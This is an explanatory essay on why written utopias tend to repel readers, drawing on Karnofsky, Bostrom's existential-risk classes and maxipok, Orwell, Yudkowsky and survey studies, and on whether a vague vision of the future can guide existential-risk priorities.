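# Why a good long-term future is hard to describe, and whether a vague vision of it can guide existential-risk priorities

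## The question and the ideas behind it

Some philosophers and philanthropists hold that humanity's long-term future could be far better than the present, and that protecting it from catastrophe is among our highest moral priorities. They base this view on a comparison between a wonderful future and its absence. They are therefore asking others to give great weight to the loss of something that they admit they cannot describe in a way most people find attractive.

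Many utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look like dystopias to modern readers, as Forethought's essay *Viatopia* (2026) points out, and we should expect our descendants to find any utopia of ours just as repellent. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports asking several hundred survey respondents to rate the most appealing descriptions of utopia he could find and some he wrote himself. None averaged as much as 4 on a 5-point scale. The moral philosopher William MacAskill, a prominent advocate of protecting the long-term future, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours: "I have no clue what that good society looks like." He was talking about a society of humans and trillions of AI beings, which is a harder case than most.

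Karnofsky uses "utopia" to mean a future much better than the present, though not necessarily a perfect one. A blueprint is a detailed description of a good society, meant for people to build or aim at. Someone who believes a far better future is possible but has no blueprint for it holds only a vague vision. The question is whether a vague vision is enough to guide decisions about which dangers to work on and how much to give up to reduce them.

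People usually know what they stand to lose, as a family does when it insures its house, but nobody knows the far future that well. Karnofsky worries that if the idea of picturing a utopia seems absurd, people will fail to feel how much is at stake, dismiss the question of humanity's long-term direction, and think only about nearer concerns.

### Karnofsky's three claims

His answer comes in a companion essay published a week later. Holden Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia* (2021), offers no single picture of the good future. He lays out a range instead. At the cautious end is a world exactly like ours except that cancer does not exist; at the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. In between he puts worlds in which nobody needs to work for food or medicine and people spend their time on art, games and science. He also imagines a waiting room with a door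 to each of these worlds, where every citizen picks a door and a rule for reconsidering the choice. He does not expect any of this to satisfy most readers fully. He hopes that each reader will find some point on the range that would. From there he argues for a position that contains three separate claims:

1. A glorious future is possible, although we cannot now describe it satisfyingly or agree on it.
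2. Humanity can get there one step at a time, without a blueprint.
3. We should care a great deal about anything that threatens to cut that future off.

Descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien, and Karnofsky thinks they would sound that way even if a glorious future were entirely real. If he is right, the failure of these descriptions is little evidence against such a future. He offers less support for the positive claim that a glorious future is possible. Almost everyone would agree that a world without cancer, hunger or violence would be better than ours, but a "glorious" future would have to be much better than that. He disagrees with the view that people with unlimited power would create new problems as fast as they solved the old ones, like the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. His disagreement rests on a conviction held "at a gut level", which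 he calls a kind of faith in the unseen and considers rational.

The claim about small steps is about how societies change. In real life, he writes, people will make many separate decisions, try things, and drop some of them, rather than design a utopia from first principles and then build it. Suppose deep emotional calm became easy to attain. Many people might choose it, others might come to feel that it was draining life of its interest, and part of the world might then decide against it. He thinks the world has improved by this sort of process so far. Much about modern life would horrify a visitor from 300 years ago, yet someone who lived through all 300 years in order "might feel okay about it". This is a thought experiment, and its conclusion is tentative. He also says the process will lead somewhere better than anything we can imagine only if all goes well, which he calls far from a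 given.

He says we should value preventing the worst catastrophes far more than we would if we cared only about the people directly affected, because the loss of a glorious future is a special kind of tragedy. He does not specify how much more.

Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others. A glorious future might be possible, but small, welcome steps might only ever lead to a comfortable one. Preventing catastrophe would then protect less than Karnofsky hopes. Or centuries of such steps might produce a world free of disease and war that could not get any better. Losing that world would still be terrible, but less of a loss than the word "glorious" implies. A person might also believe that a glorious future is possible and that small steps can lead there, yet still think that we owe more to people alive today than to people who may never exist.

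### Existential risk and existential catastrophe

A threat to the whole future is usually called an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the concept in *Existential Risks*, for risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives a more widely used definition, which adds that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for desirable development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that Bostrom defines the risk and leaves readers to infer what the catastrophe is. The implied definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such a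 catastrophe.

"Humanity" has a wide meaning in these definitions. If our descendants change so much that biologists would no longer class them as *Homo sapiens*, that is not necessarily a catastrophe. If intelligent life realises a good part of its potential before the slow running-down of the universe ends it, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

He sorts existential risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

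| Class | What happens | Does the definition include a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put it right | Yes |
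| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them | Yes |

Three of the four classes leave people alive, at least at first. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) give the example of a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone starves. If existential catastrophe meant only extinction, the catastrophe would be the eruption. But the worst of the damage came when the regime made escape impossible, because after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes the general point that extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe.

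The word "desirable" requires a judgement about what is good. Bostrom gives the example of a future in which machines replace biological intelligence but were not built to be conscious. Their civilisation might be enormously rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. If value requires experience, this is a flawed realisation and about as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks knowledge or beauty has value even if nobody experiences it could classify the same future differently, and no further fact about the machines would settle the matter. Bostrom had already noticed a more awkward case in 2002, which he leaves unsolved. If the best future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, a smooth transition to a splendid world eighty years from now could itself be an existential disaster, because nearly all of us would be dead by then.

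So the difficulty of describing a good future also makes existential catastrophe hard to define, though some cases are clear. As Bostrom says, people who disagree deeply about the ideal society can still agree that a small population scraping a miserable living from a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused, has lost something enormous. Extinction is easier to define but no easier to evaluate. Greaves points out that some philosophers doubt it would be very bad, either because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness or because humans do so much harm to other species. She thinks even these philosophers would probably find the wider concept of existential catastrophe useful, since a permanent tyranny would count as a catastrophe on their views too.

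Some knowledge of what a good future looks like can also be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, the offer would still be an existential risk, since we might choose a future that looks best at the time and turns out to be dismal.

### Expected value and maxipok

Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their example so that the tyranny leaves a slight chance of escape. It is then unclear whether the tyranny is a catastrophe, because humanity has not permanently lost its potential, yet we would want to avoid this regime for the same reasons as the inescapable one. They conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about.

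Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Take a future with two possible outcomes. With probability 0.8 things go well and the future has a value of 100. With probability 0.2 there is an existential catastrophe, and the value is 0. The expected value is

(0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 0) = 80.

Now suppose a donor can spend a sum of money in one of two ways. The money can cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.19, which raises the expected value by 1, to 81, or it can buy a certain benefit today worth 0.5. On these figures the donor should reduce the risk. But if the good outcome is worth only 10, the same cut in risk gains 0.1, and the donor should buy the benefit today. The two options are equal when the good outcome is worth 50.

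The ranking therefore depends on the value assigned to a future that nobody can picture. A rough estimate may be enough, however. A donor who is confident that the good outcome is worth far more than 50 does not need to know whether the right figure is 100 or 10,000.

Bostrom believes that the true figure is astronomically high. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the planet alone could hold 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. He assumes that most lives have significant positive value, and he does not need to describe any of them. From such numbers he draws maxipok, a rule of thumb he first stated in 2002: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He recommends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, but says it is not absolutely valid, because there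 are other moral ends.

Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Some physical accident could always destroy us whatever we did, so under maximin we would plan for imminent extinction, and Bostrom remarks that we should then start partying. Under maxipok, we maximise the probability of an OK outcome, whether barely OK or magnificent.

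Karnofsky's conclusion is more modest than maxipok. It allows someone to care a great deal about threats to the future and still spend most of her time and money on poverty. Under maxipok, she should put existential safety first whenever she acts for the good of humankind as a whole.

### What a vision of the future might do

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and reasoning, elteerkers and Skoglund collect reasons for thinking more about very good futures. Three of their reasons are that a vision of such a future might show that something is at stake, help to rank actions, or move people to act. A vision can succeed at one of these and be useless for the others.

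Showing that something is at stake requires the least detail about the future. Forethought gives the example of a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. The main evidence here is philosophical argument, since the issue is whether a future can be worth protecting when we know so little about it. Written utopias and surveys provide more limited evidence. They can show whether people find any whole picture attractive and whether they agree on parts of one, such as the absence of hunger, but polls cannot measure how good a future would actually be.

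Ranking actions requires much more. Suppose two projects reduce existential risk by the same amount, and one of them also makes a very good future more likely. Other things equal, elteerkers and Skoglund would choose that one, and they suggest that this may favour work on AI safety over work on nuclear security, because safe AI could do more good than nuclear technology. Using this rule requires some idea of which futures are very good and what leads to them. They add that if the future is likely to be worse than we assume, some effort should shift from ensuring survival to improving what comes after it. Formal models can show how such rankings change with the assumptions. The historical record of gradual reform also matters, because survival alone is worth more if societies tend to improve afterwards.

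Experiments can directly test whether a vision motivates people, and the results so far are mixed. In experiments that Julian Fernando summarises in the conference proceedings *Project Earthrise*, people who wrote about a green utopia became more motivated to change their society, while people who wrote about a science-fiction one did not. *What could be?*, a psychology paper on the content of utopian visions, cites a study in which imagining an ideal society made climate campaigners less exhausted but did not change their collective action. Testimony from people already in the field is weaker evidence. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, quoted by elteerkers and Skoglund, says that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it", but a person can want to prevent a disaster simply because it would kill the people she loves.

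A vision can also move people to do terrible things. Karnofsky mentions the worry that anyone aiming at utopia will come to think any amount of violence is justified, and notes that critics cite twentieth-century Communism as evidence for it. He treats this as a separate topic because people with strong views about the present also excuse bad means. That may be so, but it leaves open whether the promise of a perfect society makes such excuses more tempting.

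## Why written utopias put readers off

Most detailed descriptions of a good future are stories. Karnofsky looked for a social science of utopia, with data on which descriptions appeal to which people, but the only relevant field he found was Utopian Studies, which grew out of literary criticism. The main anthology he found takes nearly all its texts from fiction, and people at the annual conference talked a good deal about dystopias. Anyone who wants to learn from utopias therefore has to learn mainly from novels, and has to ask how much of a reader's dislike is for the world in the book rather than the storytelling.

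### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky finds that detailed utopias tend to have three faults, and he offers a cause for each.

Written utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, or just from struggling with them. Conflict also helps hold relationships together, since friends joke at somebody's expense and people who suffer through something together grow closer. Readers who picture a world without trouble may therefore suspect, without quite noticing, that their friendships would be different there too.

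Written utopias sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life in detail, and each appeals to only a small part of the population. Readers imagine everyone living that way, which he suggests is why utopias often feel totalitarian.

Written utopias sound alien because we value many things about our lives that we cannot easily name. An invented world has much less detail than the real one, so something always seems to be missing. People are also used to improving things a step at a time, and a world that is too many steps away makes them uneasy.

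Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community, which he knows from an encyclopedia summary. Members work four hours a day on average, can choose a new workplace each day, and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, literature, chess and tennis. He grants that almost every sentence of this sounds like an improvement on life today. Yet when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. The picture gets worse for him when he reads that members raise children communally, treat free affection as normal and have a taboo on personal thanks. They also enforce a code of conduct on themselves, with counsellors to help them follow it. Karnofsky imagines that he and his friends would all be scared to challenge the code, and that none of them would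 know who was enforcing it.

A description of a utopia can put off most readers even if nearly all of them like each detail. Suppose each detail suits 95 readers in 100, and a reader's opinion of one detail is independent of her opinion of the others. After twenty details, only about 36 readers in 100 (0.95<sup>20</sup>) will have found nothing to object to. Real societies suffer less from this, because a person who dislikes tennis can do something else.

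In *Brave New World*, Huxley uses similar features to repel the reader on purpose. His society has peace, great wealth and advanced technology, but the state engineers and raises all the children, and monogamy has disappeared. One young man remembers with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. A character known as the Savage demands poetry, danger, freedom and sin. The Controller, Mustapha Mond, replies that this means claiming the right to be unhappy, along with such things as syphilis, cancer, hunger and typhoid, and the Savage claims them all. Karnofsky suspects that turning a utopia into a dystopia, which many readers think was clever of Huxley, is easy, because anyone who reads a detailed account of a future world is already worrying about the three faults.

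Karnofsky also compares the novel with the present, observing that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but those who want to be monogamous still can be, generally without pressure. He thinks the change has done more good than harm. Plenty of people would disagree, but even they would probably choose the present over Huxley's world, where nobody can opt out. So a good part of the horror seems to come from the compulsion, which Huxley included even though peace and wealth did not require it.

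### Contrast and shock

George Orwell had complained that utopias were dull long before. Writing as John Freeman (1943) in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, he argued that all attempts to describe permanent happiness had failed. Karnofsky dates the essay to 1948, but the left-wing weekly *Tribune* published it at Christmas 1943. The essay refers to the war throughout, including the thousands of men who would bleed to death in the Russian snow that Christmas Day.

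Orwell's example of a successful description of happiness is the Cratchit family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. He thinks they are convincing because they have enough to eat for once, and Christmas comes only once a year. H. G. Wells imagined worlds without war, poverty, dirt or disease. Orwell says everyone wants to be rid of those things, but he questions whether anyone wants to live in the worlds that result. Jonathan Swift could be devastating about human folly, but the race of noble horses he invented and admired is dreary. Preachers have terrified congregations with their descriptions of Hell, but they fall back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss" to describe Heaven.

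Orwell concludes that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot even imagine it, except by contrast. Medieval songs about spring were joyful because spring meant fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. Overworked people pictured Heaven as endless rest. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with a toothache who thinks happiness means not having a toothache.

People may need contrast only to describe happiness, in which case the citizens of a utopia could be perfectly happy but hard to write about. The stronger claim, that people need contrast to feel happy, matters much more because it would make permanent happiness impossible. Orwell's evidence comes mostly from books, so it mainly supports the weaker claim. The stronger one has some merit, since most people would tire of an endless holiday, but contrast does not require misery. Hikers enjoy their supper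 because they are hungry, and they need not be poor to enjoy it.

Orwell thought socialists should keep pursuing their goal even though they could not describe it. Their real aim, he wrote, was human brotherhood, and happiness might never be more than a by-product. He argued that people died in the Gestapo's prisons because they wanted a world where people loved each other instead of cheating and killing each other, not because they wanted central heating. They wanted that world "as a first step", and trying to foresee the later steps in detail would only confuse matters. He added that people at war want peace, although the world has never known it and they cannot accurately define it.

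This is an early defence of a vague vision, and a good one where the aim is to end a known evil. But it does not fully support Karnofsky's position, because a person can want the war to stop without having any view of how good the following thousand years might be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, thinks utopias are dull because their authors try to reassure us. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that if Benjamin Franklin were dropped into the early twenty-first century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A successful future should shock us in the same way because it is better, not because it hides a dark secret.

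He tried this on himself by inventing a better world in which he would be out of place. He loves the idea of science as public knowledge, so he got rid of textbooks and made it rude to talk about science in public, for the same reason it is rude to give away the end of a film. He added every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. To his surprise, the result attracted him more than any of his serious proposals, and he began to wonder whether textbooks really should go. He tried to invent a second world that would shock him as much, but could not.

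This is one man's reaction to his own invention, but it suggests that distaste for a strange world can fade with familiarity. If we can come to like almost anything by imagining it for long enough, our later approval is weak evidence that the world is good. Yudkowsky himself rejects the inference from "this shocks you" to "this is right", because the vast majority of possible changes are for the worse. The comparison with Franklin has a similar weakness, because we judge the last 250 years by values that those years helped to form. People who grew up in a bad future might approve of it just as warmly.

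### Concrete and sublime utopias

Karnofsky finds that strange utopias put readers off, while Yudkowsky finds that readers get bored when a utopia is too familiar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between concrete and sublime utopias helps explain how both can be right.

A concrete utopia is a world imagined in specific, human-scale detail, as most novelists do. Carlsmith worries that such worlds are too small, because they tend to contain people much like us who, say, hold their property in common or have freer sex lives. He is less concerned that they may be unappealing, since our failure to describe a perfect society tells us very little about what is possible. In 2015 Bostrom illustrated the problem of smallness by supposing that the great apes had once debated whether to evolve into humans, and had listed having a lot of bananas as an advantage. Humans can have unlimited bananas,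 but the apes would have missed nearly everything else about being human. Bostrom thinks we would make the same kind of mistake if we used our present brains to decide what is best for a civilisation a billion years from now.

The story assumes that far more capable minds could have far better lives, and that it would be good to create them. Someone who thinks the best life is an ordinary human life without its evils has no reason to find Wells's world too small. The story is also worse for the apes that did not become human, since humans have put every other species of great ape in danger of extinction.

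A sublime utopia is one that its author presents as beyond our present understanding. Carlsmith compares two ideas of heaven. In one, angels sing hymns and you are with your family again. Someone who dislikes hymns might object to that. The other is eternal union with God in perfect love, which is hard to object to but also hard to look forward to, because we have so little idea what it would be like.

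Carlsmith's favourite example of the sublime kind is *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), written as a letter to the reader from a possible future self. The future self keeps saying that words can't describe life in Utopia, that a pen is as little use for the task as it would be against a charging war elephant, and that the best moment of the reader's life is as far from life there as the word "sun", written in yellow ink, is from the sun. The letter does recommend defeating ageing and disease, expanding the mind, and rebuilding the brain so that it feels far more pleasure and less pain. But it offers "no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap", and warns that fools will build fools' paradises.

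Bostrom's letter contains very little about what people in utopia do on an ordinary day. Some of its few details are charming but slight, such as the inhabitants sprinkling pleasure in their tea and finding it tragedy enough when a snowman melts in spring. That last detail revives Karnofsky's worries about dullness. Bostrom often relies instead on words like "bliss" and "delight", the vocabulary Orwell complained of in accounts of Heaven. Bostrom admits that these words are "like arrows shot at the moon", and to give them some content he asks readers to remember their own best moments and imagine something much further in the same direction.

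A writer therefore has to trade vividness against openness. Readers can picture a particular life, but many of them will not want it, and it may be far too modest. Leaving the details open lets each reader suppose that she would keep whatever she loves most, but it gives her nothing to picture. Karnofsky noticed the same trade-off, which he calls a kind of paradox, in the philosopher Robert Nozick's utopia, a framework in which people join or leave communities as they please.

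### Karnofsky's four doors

Karnofsky's solution is to consider a range of worlds, from today's world without cancer to one of constant maximum pleasure. He assumes each has the wealth, technology and good policy it needs. The most cautious world has none of the three faults, but it is not very inspiring. Also removing hunger, violence, racism and other diseases makes it much better without making it strange. The most radical world has all three faults to an extreme degree, and he expects many people to regard it as a dystopia.

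He puts more work into the worlds in between. In the more cautious of these, people live comfortably without needing a job and spend their time on art, games and science, and nobody can physically force anyone else to do anything. People still own property, some more than others. They also fail at their ambitions, envy their rivals and laugh at one another's taste. One of their artworks is a simulation in which you live the first fifty years of a twentieth-century life. You fall in love, marry at about 25 and divorce painfully at about 50. The simulation ends shortly afterwards, when you wander into a bar where the band is playing a song that perfectly fits the moment, and critics review the whole simulation as a song.

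This answers Orwell quite well, because the artist supplies the contrast and nobody has to be poor. But Orwell had considered manufactured hardship and found it absurd. The literary scholar John Farrell (2023), in *George Orwell’s Dystopian Socialism*, quotes Orwell's fear that utopians would end up creating "artificial dangers in order to exercise their courage". Karnofsky's world has virtual wars, which players may enjoy greatly, but fighting in them isn't brave because those who die only leave the game.

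The more radical in-between world is much the same, except that nearly everyone has become far calmer through meditation and similar practices. People feel less jealousy and suffer less when they fail. Karnofsky concedes that even this change makes the world sound a bit more dull, homogeneous and alien.

The waiting room has a door to each of these four worlds. A citizen can choose to remember that she is free to leave, and return whenever she silently recites a pass code. Or she can choose to forget, and return after ten years to choose again. People live long enough to try each world about twice, for 60 or 70 years at a time. Anyone can design a new world and add a door to it. Karnofsky finds this arrangement somewhat plausible and satisfying, but he would not say that of any of the four worlds on its own.

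The waiting room deals well with homogeneity, since nobody has to live somebody else's idea of a good life, but it does much less about strangeness. It relies heavily on what Karnofsky calls digital people, and on memories that a person can switch off, so in some ways it is more alien than anything in *Walden Two*. To protect people who have chosen to forget, he stipulates that others cannot reliably convince them that the waiting room exists. Some citizens would therefore spend years mistaken about the basic facts of their lives. Many readers will find this sinister, even though those citizens agreed to it beforehand. Separate worlds also do not help a couple who want to stay together but prefer different doors.

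The vividness still comes from the four worlds, and the openness from a room that nobody would want to live in. Karnofsky hopes each reader will find a satisfying point on the range, but he has not tested this. Some readers may settle near the cautious end, with a future worth wanting but well short of glorious. The range does show that a writer can make a world more familiar or more radical by degrees, so our dislike of the extremes is not reason enough to dismiss the whole idea of utopia.

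### Bad imagination, bad stories or a real conflict?

Stories need trouble, which explains some of the failures. The utopias that Karnofsky considers most successful today are probably *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and most of the action in both takes place where an advanced civilisation meets hostile ones. But the needs of fiction don't explain everything, because plain descriptions also fail to win people over. Karnofsky recoiled from a summary of *Walden Two* that had hardly any plot, and the respondents in his survey were lukewarm about short descriptions. The preachers in Orwell's essay wanted to save souls rather than to entertain, but their descriptions of Heaven were no more appealing.

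Stories can also keep an audience interested without hunger or war. For a glimpse of his more cautious in-between world, Karnofsky suggests in *Utopia links* watching programmes like *The Great British Baking Show* or *Ted Lasso*, where the drama comes from competition and relationships rather than from violence or poverty. He admits that it takes some mental gymnastics to see them as utopias.

The limits of imagination explain more. If Franklin would recoil from our world, and we would recoil from a good future, then recoil is weak evidence about how good a world is. Suppose, for illustration, that readers recoil from 90% of accurate descriptions of wonderful worlds and from 99% of accurate descriptions of bad ones. A reader who thought a described world equally likely to be wonderful or bad, and then recoiled from it, should raise her probability that it is bad from 50% to only about 52%.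 On figures like these, Karnofsky is right that the failure of written utopias is very weak evidence against a glorious future, though it is not evidence for one either.

But perhaps readers understand these worlds well and dislike them because each one gives up something essential. Farrell makes the best case for this view in *The Utopian Dilemma in the Western Political Imagination*, where he argues that people want dignity and distinction as well as the good things of life. When King Lear's daughters take away his knights because he does not need them, he answers that even the poorest beggars have something beyond what they need, and that without it a man's life is worth no more than an animal's. Montesquieu said that it would be easy to be happy, but we want to be happier than other people.

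Wealth can satisfy the first desire for everyone, but not the second, because distinction is relative. However rich a society becomes, only a tenth of its people can be in the top tenth. Farrell points out that hundreds of millions of people now have safer food, better medicine and faster travel than Napoleon had, but are not correspondingly content, since their neighbours have these things too. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Karnofsky quotes, says that we praise peace and prosperity but really crave fights we might win, mainly at other people's expense, and that a utopia offers few excuses for such fights. We also cannot simply choose distinction over equality, because the people at the bottom of any hierarchy have dignity too.

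Danger raises the same kind of problem. The Savage wants courage to be possible, and courage requires that something can really go wrong. If a billion people each take a one-in-a-million risk of death, about a thousand of them will die, and a society can't prevent those deaths while keeping the risk. It could alter its citizens to stop wanting risk or distinction, but that is roughly what Huxley's state does, and people who value those things would consider it a further loss. If this is right, no writer, however imaginative, can describe a world that fully satisfies us, because no such world is possible.

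Farrell doubts that anyone can solve the dilemma, but he leaves open whether it comes from human nature or only from Western history. He reports that psychologists agree that people in all societies care about status, but disagree about whether we evolved to seek it or learn to. He also reports that people compare themselves with their peers, which gives some grounds for hope. Splitting a thousand people from one contest into a hundred contests of ten raises the number of winners from one to a hundred. Karnofsky's world of countless games and tastes would therefore let many more people excel at something, though most would still lose most of the time.

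The world could still be much better despite this conflict. In another column in the same issue of *Tribune*, which Farrell quotes, Orwell wrote that socialists do not claim to be able to make the world perfect, only "to be able to make it better". People who compete over cakes are much better off than people who compete over bread, even if somebody has to come last. The conflict is a bigger problem for the hope of a glorious future. Everyone can have enough to eat, but if much of what people want is to be ahead of others, then beyond a certain level of comfort one person's gain is largely another's loss, and further centuries of progress would add less than Karnofsky hopes.

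## What people say an ideal world would contain

A few researchers have asked people what they want from a better world, mostly through online questionnaires. Respondents agree closely about what such a world should be free of, but much less about what it should be like.

### Ratings of whole worlds

Karnofsky recruited his survey respondents through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. None of the full descriptions reached an average of 4 out of 5, but he reports in the companion essay that some single properties averaged 4.5 or more: "No one goes hungry", no violent conflict, and no discrimination by race or gender.

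The highest-scoring description was about freedom. It describes a world where people can do whatever they want unless they interfere with someone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and they choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Technology and wealth let everyone afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Karnofsky hadn't expected this description to score highest, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. Another description he wrote, which centered on government, scored very poorly.

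It is hard to tell what people liked about the winner. Anyone who believed that everyone in this world was fulfilled should have given it close to full marks, so many respondents probably doubted that the rules would have that effect, or disliked the rules anyway. Karnofsky also tested a version that did not mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment, and it still came third, which suggests that freedom has some appeal of its own. But the other descriptions in the top five all emphasised plenty, and people may value freedom mainly when they have the means to use it. The failure of one government-centred description is weak evidence that people dislike government, because another writer might have done better by describing, for example, good trains and public libraries.

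In *Greens or space invaders*, Julian Fernando and colleagues asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine life in a future city and write a few sentences about it. Some read about a green utopia with clean energy, plenty of wildlife, and just enough to share so that nobody is poor. Others read about a science-fiction utopia where everyone has access to material wealth, and robots and computers meet almost every need and desire. Participants then rated how much they liked the city, from 1 to 7, on statements such as "This is the kind of society that I would love to live in".

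The table compares these ratings with Karnofsky's by showing how far up its scale each average falls. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

| What people rated | Average | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's best full description | Below 4 out of 5 | Below 75% |
| Karnofsky's three single properties | 4.5 or more out of 5 | At least 88% |
| Green city, first experiment | 5.02 out of 7 | 67% |
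| Green city, second experiment | 5.54 out of 7 | 76% |
| High-tech city, first experiment | 4.50 out of 7 | 58% |
| High-tech city, second experiment | 4.25 out of 7 | 54% |

The gap between the cities could easily be chance in the first experiment, but it was clear in the second, larger one. The green city scored about as high as any whole world in the table, but well below "no one goes hungry". People disagreed a lot about the high-tech city, which some would love to live in and others would hate. The standard deviation of its ratings was about 2 points in both experiments, roughly what you would get if equal numbers of people had chosen each answer from 1 to 7.

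In the first experiment, people also judged the high-tech city less warm than their own lives, although they had read nothing about how its citizens treat each other. Karnofsky similarly read *Walden Two* and imagined fake smiles that the book does not describe. In *Imagining Our Future*, Fernando mentions other research in which people expected future societies to become more competent and technological but less warm and moral. A writer describing a high-tech future may therefore have to overcome readers' expectation that people in it will be cold. The experiments do not show that people prefer moderation to abundance as such, because the cities also differed in wildlife, pollution and the role of machines.

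### Utopias that people choose for themselves

*Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) examined how ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States imagine an ideal society. Most people's ideals fell into one of four groups, which were modern green, primitivist, futurist and religious utopias. The researchers regard this as convergence that could give people in different countries some common ground. The similarity across such different places is striking, but a primitivist and a futurist would still find it hard to share a world, so perhaps people would be happier with worlds of their own.

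In *What could be?*, 509 North Americans described a future in which one problem they cared about had been solved: economic inequality, climate change or gun regulation. They then rated their own futures, and a statistical analysis sorted them into three groups. The largest group, 72% of participants, found their future desirable and good for others. Another 22% were neutral about theirs, and 6% had imagined something they did not want at all. So more than a quarter failed to produce a future they clearly liked, even though they could write whatever they wanted. Some may have misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. *What could be?* also reports tests of whether the neutral group were weighing up risks or felt threatened by change, but their writing did not contain more of the language that either explanation would predict.

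People across the political spectrum think about ideal societies. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) analysed seven online samples totalling 1,413 people from the United States and Australia. Participants rated statements such as "I often think about what an ideal society might look like" from 1 to 7, and every sample averaged slightly above the midpoint. Americans at both political extremes scored a little higher than those in the centre. Australians on the left scored higher than those on the right, although the right had begun to catch up in later samples. These differences are small, and the figures for the Australian right are unreliable because only three of the 630 people in the last two Australian samples called themselves very right-wing. Utopian thinkers on the left and right can also want different utopias. The researchers count "Make America Great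 Again", which looks to the past, as a utopian vision.

### Why people agree about evils

One reason is that a full description has more details for readers to object to. "No one goes hungry" also leaves out how hunger would end and what that would cost. Someone who thinks markets would end hunger and someone who thinks the state should feed everyone can both give it 5 out of 5. They start to disagree when a description includes the institutions, as Karnofsky's descriptions of freedom and government did. Gun laws are an even clearer case. *What could be?* asked some people who wanted stricter gun laws and some who wanted looser ones to describe an ideal future. Both sides would presumably like fewer murders, but each side's ideal is close to what the other is campaigning against.

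So people do agree about evils, but they might still disagree about how to remove them or what to do next.

### How much of a good thing people want

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people how much of various good things they would choose if they could have any amount. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine places, including Peru and Japan, and their second covered 27 countries. The abstract gives the second sample as 6,239 people, but the analysis used 5,650, after excluding those who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check.

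Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 to 100. The averages were mostly between 70 and 80. Hornsey says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* that people wanted "about 75% of a good thing". In the first study, more than a third chose complete health, but fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness.

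That summary is a little misleading, because the top of the scale was not always the best option. For happiness, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". A woman who would want to grieve if her mother died has to choose a lower number to describe her ideal life, which includes some grief. Someone with "100% unshakeable self-esteem" might never feel ashamed of anything, which isn't ideal either. These answers are good evidence against constant bliss, the radical end of Karnofsky's range, but they don't show that people would be content with three-quarters of the life they want.

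The answers about health are stranger, because most people chose less than complete health even though it has no obvious drawback. It seems unlikely that so many of them actually want imperfect health. Some may have felt that asking for everything was greedy or unrealistic, or may avoid the ends of scales. If so, these reasons probably lowered their other answers too.

Hornsey and colleagues avoided the problem of scales for lifespan and intelligence by letting people write in any number. In the first study, the median person wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally. With a magic pill for eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, though 29.3% wanted to live forever. The median with the pill also varied widely between samples from the same country, rising from 150 to 500 in Peru between the two studies and falling from about 200 to 120 in China. A median can jump like this when some people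 want about a century and others want eternity, because a small change in the size of each group moves the middle a long way. A single modest wish about lifespan doesn't describe such a population well.

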